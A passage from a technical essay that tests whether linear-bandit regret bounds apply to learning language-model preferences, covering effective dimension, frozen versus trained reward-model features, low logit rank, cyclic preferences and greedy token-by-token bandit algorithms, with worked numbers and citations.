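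Preference datasets are much smaller. With 400,000 ratings, the bound is 6.5 per round, but a learner can't lose more than 1 per round. The bound only becomes informative after d² rounds, or 17 million.

The full d may overstate the difficulty, because embeddings of real text tend to vary much more in some directions than in others. The effective dimension takes this into account. *Online SuBmodular + SuPermodular (BP) Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2022) defines it as

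d_eff = sum over i of e_i/(e_i + λ)

where e_i measures how far the responses tried so far spread along the i-th principal direction. A direction with a large spread counts as almost 1, and one with a spread far below λ counts as almost 0. *Finite-Time Analysis of Kernelised Contextual Bandits* (2013) introduced a version of this quantity to bound regret in spaces with infinitely many dimensions.

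Suppose that after 810,000 rounds the spread is 16,200 in each of 50 directions and 0.01 in each of the other 4,046. With λ = 1, the effective dimension is 90, of which the 50 main directions contribute 50 and the others contribute 40 in total. If 90 replaces 4,096 in the bound, 810,000 rounds are enough for an average regret of 0.1.

This saving depends on the weak directions having little effect on reward. Ordinary embeddings contain information about negation but give it little weight, so the direction that separates "safe" from "not safe" could be one of the 4,046 weak directions. θ would then need a large component in that direction, and b grows with the length of θ. The effective dimension also describes only the responses tried so far, and it can rise when a learner tries unusual ones.

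Another way to reduce the dimension is to assume that most coordinates of θ are zero. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, proved that if only k coordinates are nonzero, the estimation error from n comparisons falls from order d/n to order k log(d/k)/n. For d = 2,048 and k = 100, the second rate is about a seventh of the first. They also trained a linear head on frozen features from Llama-3.2-1B, with a penalty that sets unhelpful weights to zero. This improved accuracy by at least 3% over a head without the penalty. The number of useful features had not settled at a fixed k, since the head used about 4.5% of the 2,048 features when trained on 800 comparisons and 7.5% when trained on 3,200.

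### Why a linear last layer doesn't establish the assumption

Reward models end in a linear layer, the head, but this does not guarantee linear realizability in a fixed embedding. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) explains that training usually changes both the head and the language model beneath it, the backbone, to fit the same preference data.

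The regret bound requires that the embedding φ be fixed before the data arrive and that the true reward be linear in φ. As with smoothness, some embedding always makes the reward linear, so the assumption is substantive only if the learner already has such an embedding.

Suppose the training data contain only two of the four answers about the safe drug, "It is safe", with reward 1, and "It is dangerous", with reward 0. One network learns a feature that equals 1 when the answer contains "safe", and another learns a feature that equals 1 when the answer is true. Both fit the data perfectly with a linear head, but they predict opposite rewards for "It isn't safe" and "It isn't dangerous". If reward were known in advance to be linear in the truth feature, the two ratings would be enough to predict the rewards of the other answers. They aren't enough when the feature is also learned from the data,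 and a confidence ellipsoid computed for the learned feature leaves out the uncertainty about which feature is right.

Latham and Moharrami (2026) assume linear rewards in the theorems of *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. They acknowledge that although φ can be a frozen neural network, "a fitted linear head does not by itself establish realizability". Their confidence bound also doesn't automatically cover reward models whose features and head are trained together. Yao and colleagues say they fix φ for simplicity, although the InstructGPT team trained it.

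A developer could train a backbone, freeze it, and then collect new ratings to train a new linear head. The features would be fixed before the developer collected the new ratings, but the true reward might still not be linear in them.

### Frozen features compared with trained ones

If the true reward were linear in a pretrained model's features, training those features further would bring little benefit once there was enough data to train the head. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) provide a test in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. One version kept the backbone frozen and trained only the head, and the other trained both. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each version chose the preferred response, on unseen pairs from Unified-Feedback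 and on two other datasets.

| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

On Unified-Feedback, ten times as much data raised the trained version's score by 3.3 points but didn't improve the frozen version's. This is expected if the features lack something the reward depends on, because more data can't correct that kind of error. The frozen version also had a nonlinear head, which should be able to represent more reward functions than a linear one. The results are therefore good evidence that these preferences aren't linear in Gemma-2B's original features.

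Frozen features do better in other settings. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained small nonlinear models on frozen Gemma-2B embeddings and compared them with reward models that adapt the language model. The frozen embeddings matched the adapted models on a harmlessness dataset. On a helpfulness dataset, they trailed the adapted Gemma-2B, which gained more from additional and cleaner labels, but they did as well or better when labels were few or noisy. The labels came from another reward model instead of people, so the experiment measures how well embeddings can reproduce that model's scores.

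A recent experiment with linear heads gives a more favourable result. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicts five aspects of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, from frozen Qwen3 features. Each head is linear except for a final function that keeps its score between 1 and 5. The method ranks responses by the average of their five scores. These are the average accuracies over four benchmarks, in percent.

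| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original features, frozen, with linear predictors | 64.68 | 66.00 |
| Features first trained on preferences, then frozen, with linear predictors | 66.02 | 68.06 |
| Ordinary reward model, trained on preferences | 61.25 | 62.46 |

The original features beat the ordinary reward model by more than three points, but the linear predictors learned from detailed scores by two large language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, while the reward model learned only which response in each pair was preferred. The first two rows differ only in their features, so comparing them better isolates the effect of training the features on preferences, which helped at both sizes.

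The predictors also had far more features than the 4,096 in the earlier calculation. Wang and colleagues combined the states of six layers, which gives 49,152 numbers per response for the larger model. With d at that value, reaching an average regret of 0.1 would take about 240 billion rounds. The predictors trained on only 18,800 scored responses, so their accuracy must come from structure in the data that the worst-case bound does not assume.

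### What approximate linearity costs

One could reply that rewards need only be approximately linear, with θ · φ within ε of the true reward for every response. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) work out how much a learner can still achieve under this assumption.

They first consider ratings without noise. By trying about 4d log log d well-chosen responses and fitting a linear model, a learner can find one whose reward falls short of the best by no more than about

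2ε(1 + √(2d))

For d = 4,096, this takes about 35,000 trials and the shortfall is at most 183ε, where ε is the error of the linear model. That bound is 0.18 if ε is 0.001 and 1.83 if ε is 0.01. The second bound is useless for rewards between 0 and 1, because the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway.

For some embeddings, no algorithm can do much better without an enormous number of trials. A high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular vectors. Suppose each response has one of these vectors as its embedding, and a single response earns 1 while all others earn 0. If θ is the embedding of the good response, the linear model predicts 1 for that response and nearly 0 for the rest. The reward is therefore approximately linear, yet trying one bad response gives almost no information about which response is good, just as with unrelated arms.

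To find a response within δ of the best, the learner may need at least

½ · exp( ((d − 1)/8) · (ε/δ)² )

trials. With d = 4,096, an error of 0.25 and a target within 1 of the best, this is about 4 × 10^13, or a century of ratings at a billion a day. With an error of 0.1, the same formula gives only 84, so the result is alarming only when errors are large relative to the rewards at stake. It also concerns the worst embedding, and a trained one might place good responses together.

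With noisy ratings and k possible responses, Lattimore and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

√(dT log k) + εT√d · log T

The first term grows slowly with k, even for text, because k appears only inside a logarithm. For 20-token responses to one prompt, log k is about 216, and with d = 4,096 the term falls to 0.1 per round after about 89 million rounds. But the second term grows at least in proportion to T. Even without its logarithm, it adds 64ε per round to the regret bound, or 0.64 when ε is 0.01, however long the learner continues.

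These bounds depend on the largest error over all responses, which benchmark accuracy doesn't measure. Lattimore and colleagues contrast their setting with supervised learning, where the test examples come from the same distribution as the training data and the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², without the extra factor of √d. A linear head can therefore predict most comparisons correctly and still give some rare response far too high a score. A learner that looks for the highest score is likely to find such responses. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a related problem for linear heads on frozen image-and-text features, where higher accuracy on preference pairs didn't always make the head better at picking the best of several outputs.

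### Is fine-tuning itself linear?

There is a more sophisticated argument for linear theory, which concerns a model's parameters instead of its last layer. If fine-tuning changes the parameters w only slightly from their starting values w_0, the model's output is approximately

f(x, y; w) ≈ f(x, y; w_0) + (w − w_0) · ∇f(x, y; w_0)

The gradient ∇f measures how the output responds to a small change in each parameter. It depends only on the starting model, so it is an embedding fixed before any preference data arrive. Training in this "kernel" or "lazy" regime is linear regression on the gradients, even though every layer changes. The advantage of trained over frozen backbones doesn't refute this argument, because gradients contain more information than the last layer's features.

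The approximation becomes less accurate as the parameters move further from their starting values. For example, suppose a network has a single parameter w and outputs w²s, where s is some property of the text. The linear approximation around w = 1 is s + 2s(w − 1). At w = 1.1, the true output is 1.21s and the approximation is 1.20s, but at w = 2, the true output is 4s and the approximation is only 3s.

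The gradient embedding has one coordinate per parameter. With 8 billion parameters, the d√T bound would guarantee an average regret of 0.1 only after about 6 × 10^21 rounds. However, *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) proves a bound that depends on the effective dimension of the gradients, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters.

Evidence that language models train in this regime is mixed. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, justify their linear model partly by citing "some evidence" for it from 2023. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) summarizes the 2023 work as showing that fine-tuning can exhibit kernel behaviour under specific conditions on the prompts and the scale of training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that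 fine-tuning isn't always close to linear in the earlier results, so it adds a penalty that pulls the parameters towards their starting values. This shows that developers can make fine-tuning nearly linear, but not that ordinary training of reward models is nearly linear.

Even perfectly linear training wouldn't establish realizability, because the learner would search only among linear functions of the gradients, and people's preferences could lie outside that set.

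### Preferences that no embedding can represent

So far we have assumed that a true reward exists and asked whether an embedding can represent it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers annotators with different tastes, whose combined preferences may not fit any reward function.

They study the excess loss of a reward model, the amount by which its average prediction loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every pairwise win rate. They prove that this excess loss is exactly the sum of two terms. Embedding loss is the information lost when φ maps different responses to the same point. Agreement cost is the remaining error, which arises because scores can't reproduce the win rates that can still be determined from φ's output.

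In their example, three responses form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. An embedding that distinguishes all three has no embedding loss. But the Bradley-Terry model rules out cycles, so no scores can match these win rates. The best reward model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for each pair, with an excess loss of 0.057 per pair. An embedding that merges A and C also leads to 50% predictions, because B loses to A as often as it beats C. The excess loss is again 0.057, but now all of it is embedding loss.

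Dong and colleagues prove that as embeddings distinguish more responses, a lower bound on embedding loss falls while a lower bound on agreement cost rises. In experiments on simulated preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss and agreement cost themselves followed the same pattern. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the richest embedding can be a poor choice.

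The theorem doesn't quite imply this, because if the head can be any function of the embedding, it doesn't have to use the extra detail in a richer embedding, so that detail can't raise the lowest achievable loss. In the example, the lowest achievable loss is the same for both embeddings. If an intermediate dimension is best, there must be another cause, such as an imperfect fit or a restriction on which rewards are allowed. For linear bandits, the more important result is that no embedding can make the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward correct when combined preferences contain cycles.

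Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the embedding and the reward together leads to a good balance. In their model, each round makes high-scoring responses more common in the data and then refits both. Neither term is guaranteed to fall, and the process can settle only when all responses in the data have the same score. This second result comes largely from the reweighting, which continues as long as any scores differ, so it doesn't apply directly to a reward model trained once on a fixed dataset.

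### Finding the response with the highest score

Suppose the reward is exactly linear and the learner already knows θ. It still has to find the response that maximizes θ · φ(x, y). If every vector of length 1 were available as an arm, the best arm would be θ divided by its length. But only some vectors are embeddings of actual responses, and this one may not be. The score is linear in the embedding but not in the tokens, because φ is a large neural network.

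Finding the best response can be computationally hard even when there is no statistical problem to solve. As an extreme case, suppose the prompt contains a large number that is the product of two primes, and φ has a single coordinate, equal to 1 if the response gives the two primes and 0 otherwise. Computing φ takes one multiplication and a check that the factors are prime. The reward equals φ, so d = 1, θ = 1 and there is nothing to learn. But finding a response with a reward of 1 requires factoring the number.

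LinUCB must solve a search problem like this in every round, with an uncertainty term added to the score. Lattimore and colleagues' method needs few ratings, but choosing which responses to try takes about kd² steps for k possible responses. For 20-token responses and d = 4,096, that is about 10^101 steps.

The search is easy when the options form a short list. *OLIVIA* (2026) uses a linear bandit to choose an agent's next action from a set of candidates. The frozen language model already scores each action by multiplying its last hidden state by a vector for that action. OLIVIA replaces those vectors with ones that it updates from feedback. It treats only this choice as a bandit, not the whole language model.

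When rewards are linear, the best KL-regularized policy is a linear softmax policy, with θ · φ(x, y) replacing r(x, y) in the earlier formula. Sampling from it has the same difficulty as maximizing the score, because the formula still contains Z(x), the sum over all responses. Latham and Moharrami assume that the learner can compute this policy exactly. They note that this may be practical for a finite set of candidates but is a substantial assumption for unrestricted text.

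Foster and colleagues describe a method called XPO that needs about d²/ε² ratings to come within ε of the best regularized policy. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this is again 1.7 billion ratings, whether or not the reference model often produces good responses. But XPO has to minimize a non-convex function, and no one knows whether this can be done in a reasonable time, even for a small set of responses. Other methods that explore as efficiently either have the same problem or go through every response.

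They also prove a lower bound on computation, measured by how many samples an algorithm draws from the language model. In the worst case, this number must be large if the best policy favours responses that the reference model rarely produces. With a linear reward, the learner can therefore avoid collecting ratings on most responses, but it still has to find the good ones.

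## Low-rank structure in a model's own probabilities

The evidence that rewards are linear in a fixed embedding is weak, but there is much better evidence that the scores from which a language model computes its probabilities are approximately linear. If people's preferences were linear in the same features, the bounds for linear bandits would apply to text.

### One token ahead

Before choosing a token, a language model summarizes the prompt and prefix in a hidden state, a list of D numbers. It multiplies this hidden state by a fixed vector for each token to get the token's score, or logit. The softmax divides by the same total for every token, so the total cancels when we compare two tokens. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this to derive that the gap between the log-probabilities of two one-token responses is exactly linear in the hidden state.

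Imagine a table of next-token logits with a row for every possible prefix and a column for every token. Its rank is the smallest number of rows from which we can build all the others as weighted sums. If the model's hidden dimension D is 4,096 and its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the rank is at most 4,096, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. The bottleneck also constrains training, since *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that one update can change the table only by a matrix of rank at most 2D.

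The softmax bottleneck follows from the design of the output layer and applies to one token at a time. The model computes a new hidden state from a longer prefix for each subsequent token, so we can't infer from the bottleneck whether whole responses have linear structure.

### The extended logit matrix

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, study a larger table, the extended logit matrix. Each row is a history h, such as a prompt. Each column is a pair, consisting of a future f (some text placed after the history) and a possible next token z. The entry is the log-probability of z after h and f, minus the average log-probability of all tokens at that point:

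L(h, (f, z)) = log π(z | h, f) − average over z′ of log π(z′ | h, f)

As a toy example, suppose the histories describe four drugs, the futures are three questions, and the only possible next tokens are "yes" and "no". The entry for "no" is minus the entry for "yes", so the table shows only the "yes" entries.

| History | Is it safe? | Is it cheap? | Would you recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe and cheap. | 2 | 2 | 2 |
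| The drug is safe but expensive. | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| The drug is dangerous but cheap. | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| The drug is dangerous and expensive. | −2 | −2 | −2 |

An entry of 2 means that the model answers "yes" with 98% probability, and an entry of 1 means 88%. The third column is 0.75 times the first plus 0.25 times the second, so the matrix has rank 2. If instead the model recommended only drugs that were both safe and cheap, the third column would be 2, −2, −2, −2. No weighted sum of the other two columns gives these values, so the rank would be 3.

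A model has logit rank d if its extended logit matrix has rank at most d for every choice of histories and futures. The softmax bottleneck doesn't imply that d is small. Golowich and colleagues show that even if the next-token table had rank 1, the extended matrix could be almost arbitrary. With two-token histories and two-token futures, its rank could be as high as 2.5 billion. Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas (2026), in slides for the *ReFoRM Reading Group*, note that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, don't have low logit rank in the worst case. Whether real models have low logit rank has to be tested empirically.

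### What the measurements found

Golowich and colleagues took up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from different Wikipedia passages. The full matrix would have about 10^13 entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely next tokens for each future. They tested OLMo, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, as well as Mamba, which isn't a transformer. They also used scientific papers, code, mathematics and web text for OLMo-1b.

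They measured rank through singular values. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and its singular values σ_1, σ_2, … are the sizes of these pieces in decreasing order. Keeping the r largest pieces gives the closest matrix of rank r, with a squared error equal to the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values. In the experiments, σ_i fell roughly as a power law, i^(−α), with α = 0.536 for OLMo-7b and 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1b. Mehrotra and colleagues also list exponents for four other trained models. These exponents appear to describe squared singular values, and halving them gives 0.56 to 0.57.

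The threshold is α = 1/2 because the squares fall as i^(−2α). If α is above 1/2, their sum stays bounded as the matrix grows, so a fixed number of pieces always captures at least a fixed share of it. If α is below 1/2, the sum grows without limit, and the rank needed for a good approximation grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. The table shows the share of the total squared size that the 500 largest pieces would capture if the power laws held exactly.

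| Number of singular values | OLMo-7b, α = 0.536 | Untrained OLMo-1b, α = 0.374 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 76% | 42% |
| 10^12 | 44% | 0.4% |
| Unlimited | 39% | 0% |

A constant rank can still be large. With α = 0.536, capturing 90% of the unlimited matrix would take about 4 × 10^13 pieces. The actual share captured by a given number of pieces may be higher, because the researchers left the largest singular value out of their fit. But they also report that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, and a fall of 0.04 would put OLMo-7b below the threshold. The data therefore show that training produces a good deal of linear structure, but are less conclusive about the matrix of all possible texts.

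The KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions and those from the low-rank approximation is a more directly useful measure. It also fell as a power law for ranks from 5 to 500, and the pattern was similar in submatrices with up to 16 times fewer entries. However, the divergence is averaged over pairs of histories and futures from different passages, so the subject changes abruptly in nearly every pair. In alignment training, the response answers the prompt, and such pairs could have larger errors without changing the average much.

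### Rebuilding one prompt from others

A second experiment tests texts that do belong together. If the matrix has low rank, the row for a target prompt should be close to a weighted sum of other rows. Golowich and colleagues found such weights by regression, using 40,000 other histories and 10,000 futures. They then generated text without running the model on the target prompt. At each step they appended the tokens generated so far to each of the other histories, combined the model's logits for these texts using the fixed weights, and drew the next token.

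They did this for 50 Wikipedia prompts with OLMo-1b, generating five 15-token continuations of each. In the conference version of the paper (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026), the KL divergence from the real model, summed over the 15 tokens, was 2.85 for the weighted sum, 6.46 for an earlier checkpoint of the same model, and 17.77 for the model when it could see only the last five tokens. When they fitted the weights to only the first token of the continuation, the divergence was 10.79. Those weights worked well for the first token but failed on later ones, so the softmax bottleneck can't explain the result. When the histories and futures were made of shuffled tokens, the weighted sum's divergence was still only 4.95.

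This is good evidence that the rows are linearly dependent and that the dependence holds for natural continuations. Finding the weights still required running the model on the target prompt to get its logits after each of the 10,000 futures. The result also doesn't show that a few hundred dimensions are enough, since the regression could use 40,000 histories.

### An equivalent model that is hard to learn

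Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model has logit rank at most d at every position exactly when a version of the input-switched affine network (ISAN) with a hidden state x of d numbers can generate the same distribution. An ISAN, an architecture from 2017, draws the next token z from softmax(Bx), where B is a matrix. It then replaces x with A_z x, where each token has its own matrix A_z. In the version Golowich and colleagues use, these matrices can also depend on the position in the text.

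Low rank leads to this network because every row is a weighted sum of the rows for d chosen histories. The weights for the current history are the hidden state. Adding a token to each of the d histories gives d new rows, each a weighted sum of the rows chosen for the next position. The weights in these sums make up that token's matrix.

Even a network with d = 2 can be hard to learn from samples. Suppose a model writes 100 random bits and then a final bit. The final bit should be 1 if a secret subset of the 100 contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, but it is wrong 10% of the time. At any point, the bits so far affect the later ones only through whether the secret subset has an odd or even number of ones so far, so the matrix has at most two distinct rows. A few hundred samples contain enough information to identify the subset, but there are 2^100, or about 10^30, candidates. This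 problem is known as noisy parity, and cryptographers generally assume that no efficient algorithm can solve it.

The problem becomes easy if the learner can make logit queries, where it chooses any prefix and sees the model's exact next-token logits. The learner can query the final bit's distribution after 100 zeros, then repeat the query with a different single bit set to one each time, for 101 queries in total. If the probability of a final 1 jumps from 10% to 90%, the changed bit is in the subset.

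Golowich and colleagues prove that any model with exactly low logit rank can be learned efficiently from logit queries. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends this result to models whose logit rank is only approximately low. The algorithm represents each history as a weighted sum of a few basis histories and checks that the sum matches the history on a set of test futures. It then samples new futures, and if the match fails on one of them, it adds that future to the set and starts again. Each failure reveals a new direction, and d dimensions allow only about d of these at each position. The proof uses the elliptical potential lemma, which also bounds the total uncertainty in LinUCB.

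The theorem requires the average error of the best rank-d approximation to fall as 1/d^C for some large constant C. In OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues measured a decay of about 1/d^0.1, so halving the error takes roughly 1,000 times the rank. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that this decay is slower than the theorem requires and mention parallel work that relaxes the condition. A simplified version of the algorithm still learned a rank-4,000 imitation of a small story-writing model. The imitation produced readable but odd sentences, such as one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

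Preference learning is a different problem because the developer already has the model and its logits but doesn't know how much people value each response. Raters can't supply exact values for every possible next token.

### From probability to preference

Low logit rank alone doesn't make preferences easier to learn. If a model gives every token the same probability after every prefix, all the entries of its extended logit matrix are 0, so its logit rank is 0, the lowest possible. But people could still value its responses in any way, so the lower bound for unrelated arms applies in full.

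To connect the two, we need a statement about whole responses and a further premise about reward. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, provide the statement. They propose that for a system prompt s, a user's prompt x and a response y,

log π(y | s, x) ≈ w(s) · φ(x, y)

where w and φ are vectors with about 10,000 coordinates. This doesn't follow strictly from low logit rank. The log-probability of a response also includes the softmax total at each token, which isn't linear in the logits. These totals don't cancel when we compare two responses, because after the first difference between them their prefixes are no longer the same.

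The further premise is that reward is linear in the same features, so that r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). Write w_0 for the reference model's vector when there is no system prompt. The best KL-regularized policy is then

log π_opt(y | x) ≈ (w_0 + θ/β) · φ(x, y) − log Z(x)

Preference training would only have to move the model from w_0 to w_0 + θ/β, much as a system prompt does. With d = 10,000, the LinUCB bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 after about 10 billion ratings. But if the linear reward formula can be off by ε, Lattimore and colleagues' bound adds at least 100ε to the regret per round, so an error of 0.01 would make the guarantee useless.

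The premise is plausible for qualities that a system prompt can describe. If the reward is proportional to how much the instruction "be concise" raises a response's log-probability, then by the formula above it is approximately linear in φ, with θ proportional to w(s) − w_0. But if the model lacks the information to determine whether a drug is safe, an instruction to be truthful won't reliably favour the correct answer, so this argument gives no reason to expect truth to be linear in φ.

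Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose as a working hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly changes w, while φ stays nearly fixed and is similar across models. To test a prediction of this hypothesis, Aden-Ali and colleagues scored the pairs in ordinary preference datasets by how much a system prompt increased a model's preference for the chosen response. They then trained models on the highest-scoring pairs without that system prompt. The models moved towards the behaviour the prompt described, even when they came from a different family than the model used for scoring. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that DPO on pairs selected this way strengthens the intended trait more than DPO on a random subset.

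If φ stays fixed, the reward implied by DPO, β log(π/π_ref), is approximately β times the change in w, multiplied by φ. The experiments therefore support the view that preference training learns something close to a linear reward. They don't show that people's preferences are linear, because a model can move in the predicted direction and still rank many responses wrongly. A direct test would estimate φ, fit θ to human comparisons, and measure the errors on new prompts, including the rare responses that an optimizer might find. The earlier reward model with a frozen Gemma-2B backbone stopped improving with more data, which is a reason for caution. However, its features came from the network's last layer and may contain less information than φ.

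*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) analyses a much stronger premise, that the best correction to the logits is the same after every prefix, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. One number per token would then be enough to steer the model. The earlier safe-drug example violates this premise, because "safe" should become more likely after "It is" and less likely after "It isn't", so any fixed correction is wrong after at least one of these prefixes. The paper's guarantee allows for such errors, but it weakens as they grow and as responses get longer.

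## Building a good response one token at a time

Even when rewards are linear and the learner knows the weights, it has to search for the best response. Building the response one token at a time would make the search easy. With 50,000 tokens and 20 positions, the learner would compare a million options instead of 10^94 complete responses. But at each position the learner has to know which prefix is worth continuing, and raters score only finished texts. One solution is to assume that the quality of a prefix indicates how good its continuations will be. Another is to assume that when the best policy over complete responses has a simple form, its next-token probabilities do too.

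### The tokenized bandit

The earlier lower bound for unrelated responses comes from Shin and colleagues. It applies to what they call the tokenized multi-armed bandit, in which the prompt is the same in every round and the utility u(y) can be any function of the text. They also study a tokenized linear bandit, in which the prompt can change and the utility is θ · φ(x, y) for a known embedding φ. In both, each prefix also has a utility, and the learner can't take back a token it has picked.

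Linear rewards alone don't make the problem learnable. Shin and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order

T · (1 − 1/2^(L−2))

for responses of L tokens. Their hard case has a vocabulary of two tokens. For each prompt, one randomly placed response earns 1, and the response that differs from it only in the last token earns slightly less. Everything else, including every shorter prefix, has a utility of 0. The right prefix therefore looks no better than a wrong one until the last token, and a new prompt in the next round moves the good response somewhere else. With L = 20, the learner finds one of the two good responses about twice in a million rounds.

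The new lower bound is consistent with LinUCB's regret bound of d√T, which also assumes linear rewards, because LinUCB computes the embedding of every complete response before it picks one. Here that would take about a million computations per round, after which the good response would be obvious. The lower bound applies to a learner that commits to its tokens without such a search, so it reflects how hard it is to search, not how many ratings are needed to learn θ.

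### When shared tokens bring two texts closer

To rule out such cases, Shin and colleagues assume "diminishing distance with more commons" (DDMC). For any two different prefixes y and z of the same length, and any token τ,

|u(yτ) − u(zτ)| ≤ |u(y) − u(z)|

The assumption is that adding the same token to two prefixes never widens the gap in utility between them. Shin and colleagues argue that this is natural because users should have similar experiences with two texts that end in the same tokens. They summarize it for lay readers as "similar tokens lead to similar outcomes". This is plausible for many choices of wording. For example, a list of tips is about equally useful whether it begins "Here are" or "Below are".

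The assumption fails when a token's effect depends on what came before it. Suppose the prompt is "What is 40+7?" and each digit is a token.

| Texts compared | Utilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| "3" and "4" | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| "37" and "47" | 0 and 1 | 1 |

As answers, "3" and "4" are equally useless, but adding "7" to both separates them completely.

We could define the utility of a prefix as the highest reward that any completion of it can earn, but adding the same word to two prefixes could still widen the gap between them. The definition works for "3" and "4", because only "4" can still become 47. The gap is already 1, and adding "7" to both doesn't widen it. But "It is" and "It isn't" can both still become true answers about the safe drug, so both have a utility of 1. Adding "safe" to each makes one answer true and the other false, and the gap grows from 0 to 1.

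### Two greedy algorithms

For the linear version, Shin and colleagues propose EOFUL, which combines LinUCB with greedy token selection. At each position, the algorithm uses LinUCB's confidence ellipsoid to compute an optimistic value for the prefix extended by each possible token, then adds the token with the highest value. When the response is complete, the algorithm receives a score and updates its estimate of θ. With a vocabulary of n tokens, it computes at most nL embeddings per round.

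The theorem bounds EOFUL's regret at order cL√(dT log T). The proof treats the squared size of the ellipsoid as a constant, but it grows in proportion to d log T. If we keep that factor, the same steps give a bound of about cLd√T, ignoring logarithms, which is cL times LinUCB's bound.

The constant c comes from Shin and colleagues' further assumption that the learner's uncertainty about a prefix is at most c times its uncertainty about the complete response. They need this assumption because EOFUL learns θ only from complete responses but uses it to judge prefixes. If prefixes and complete responses used different coordinates of the embedding, ratings would give no information about the weights that matter for prefixes. In a simulation, they found a ratio of at most 1.25. But they define both the condition and the measured ratio with the matrix V, which is large in directions the learner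 has explored, whereas the proof needs the inverse of V. A prefix in an unexplored direction can therefore pass their test even though the learner is very uncertain about it.

GreedyETC handles the version with a single prompt and no linear structure. For each possible next token, it adds the token to the current prefix, closes the text with an end token and submits the result N times. It keeps the token with the best average score and moves to the next position. Once it has built a full response, it submits that response in every remaining round. For the prompt 40+7, it would first test the ten digits as complete answers, and because all of them are wrong, it would pick one by chance.

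Its guarantee requires DDMC for prefixes closed with an end token. The regret is then of order

nL · T^(2/3) · (log T)^(1/3)

according to the theorem, although the published abstract gives the smaller rate L√(T^(2/3)). The exponential dependence on length is gone, but with 50,000 tokens and 20 positions the bound falls below the maximum loss only after about 5 × 10^19 rounds. At a billion ratings a day, that is more than 100 million years. Much of this comes from the trial length in the proof, which doesn't depend on n. Balancing the cost of the trials against the cost of mistakes would replace n with n^(1/3) and reduce the figure to about 6 × 10^11 rounds, or a little over a year and a half.

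### Why an early mistake costs almost nothing

Both theorems also assume two things about the utility function. The first, monotonicity, is harmless. Under it, extra end tokens don't change the utility of a finished response, and any other token after the end can only lower it. The second, small single-level deviation, is much stronger. If the best response and any response that first differs from it at position i are both cut off after that position, the utilities of the two prefixes must differ by at most ε, where ε is of order 1/√T.

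Shin and colleagues argue that one token makes almost no difference late in a long text, and that early on there is too little text for utilities to differ much. They also suggest restricting the learner to the model's most likely tokens, which should all be reasonable. In the arithmetic example, though, "47" and "48" differ only in the last digit, but only one is right.

Together with DDMC, this assumption makes an early wrong token nearly harmless. Suppose the best response is "A B", but a greedy learner starts with C because C looks slightly better than A. The utilities of A and C differ by at most ε, so by DDMC the utilities of "A B" and "C B" also differ by at most ε. After C, the learner picks the token with the highest utility, which is at least as good as B, so its response is within ε of the best. Shin and colleagues extend this reasoning to longer responses and conclude that, when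 the utility function is known, greedy choice comes within ε of the best response.

But the assumptions imply something stronger, which doesn't depend on choosing tokens greedily. Let "C D" be any other response. "A D" first differs from "A B" at the second position, so the two are within ε of each other. C is also within ε of A, and by DDMC "C D" is at least as close to "A D" as C is to A. Every two-token response is therefore within 2ε of the best one. By the same argument, every response of up to L tokens, padded with end tokens to length L, is within Lε of the best.

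If ε is 1/√T, a learner that picks tokens at random therefore has a regret of at most L√T. For 20 tokens and 10,000 rounds, that is 2,000. EOFUL's stated bound, with d = 4,096 and c = 1, is about 390,000, even though no learner can lose more than 10,000 in that many rounds. The regret theorem is therefore no evidence that EOFUL learns anything, because its assumptions already make all responses almost equally good. The result for greedy choice is more informative when ε is larger than the regret theorem allows. If ε is 0.04, greedy choice loses at most 0.04, while a random response of 20 tokens could lose up to 0.8.

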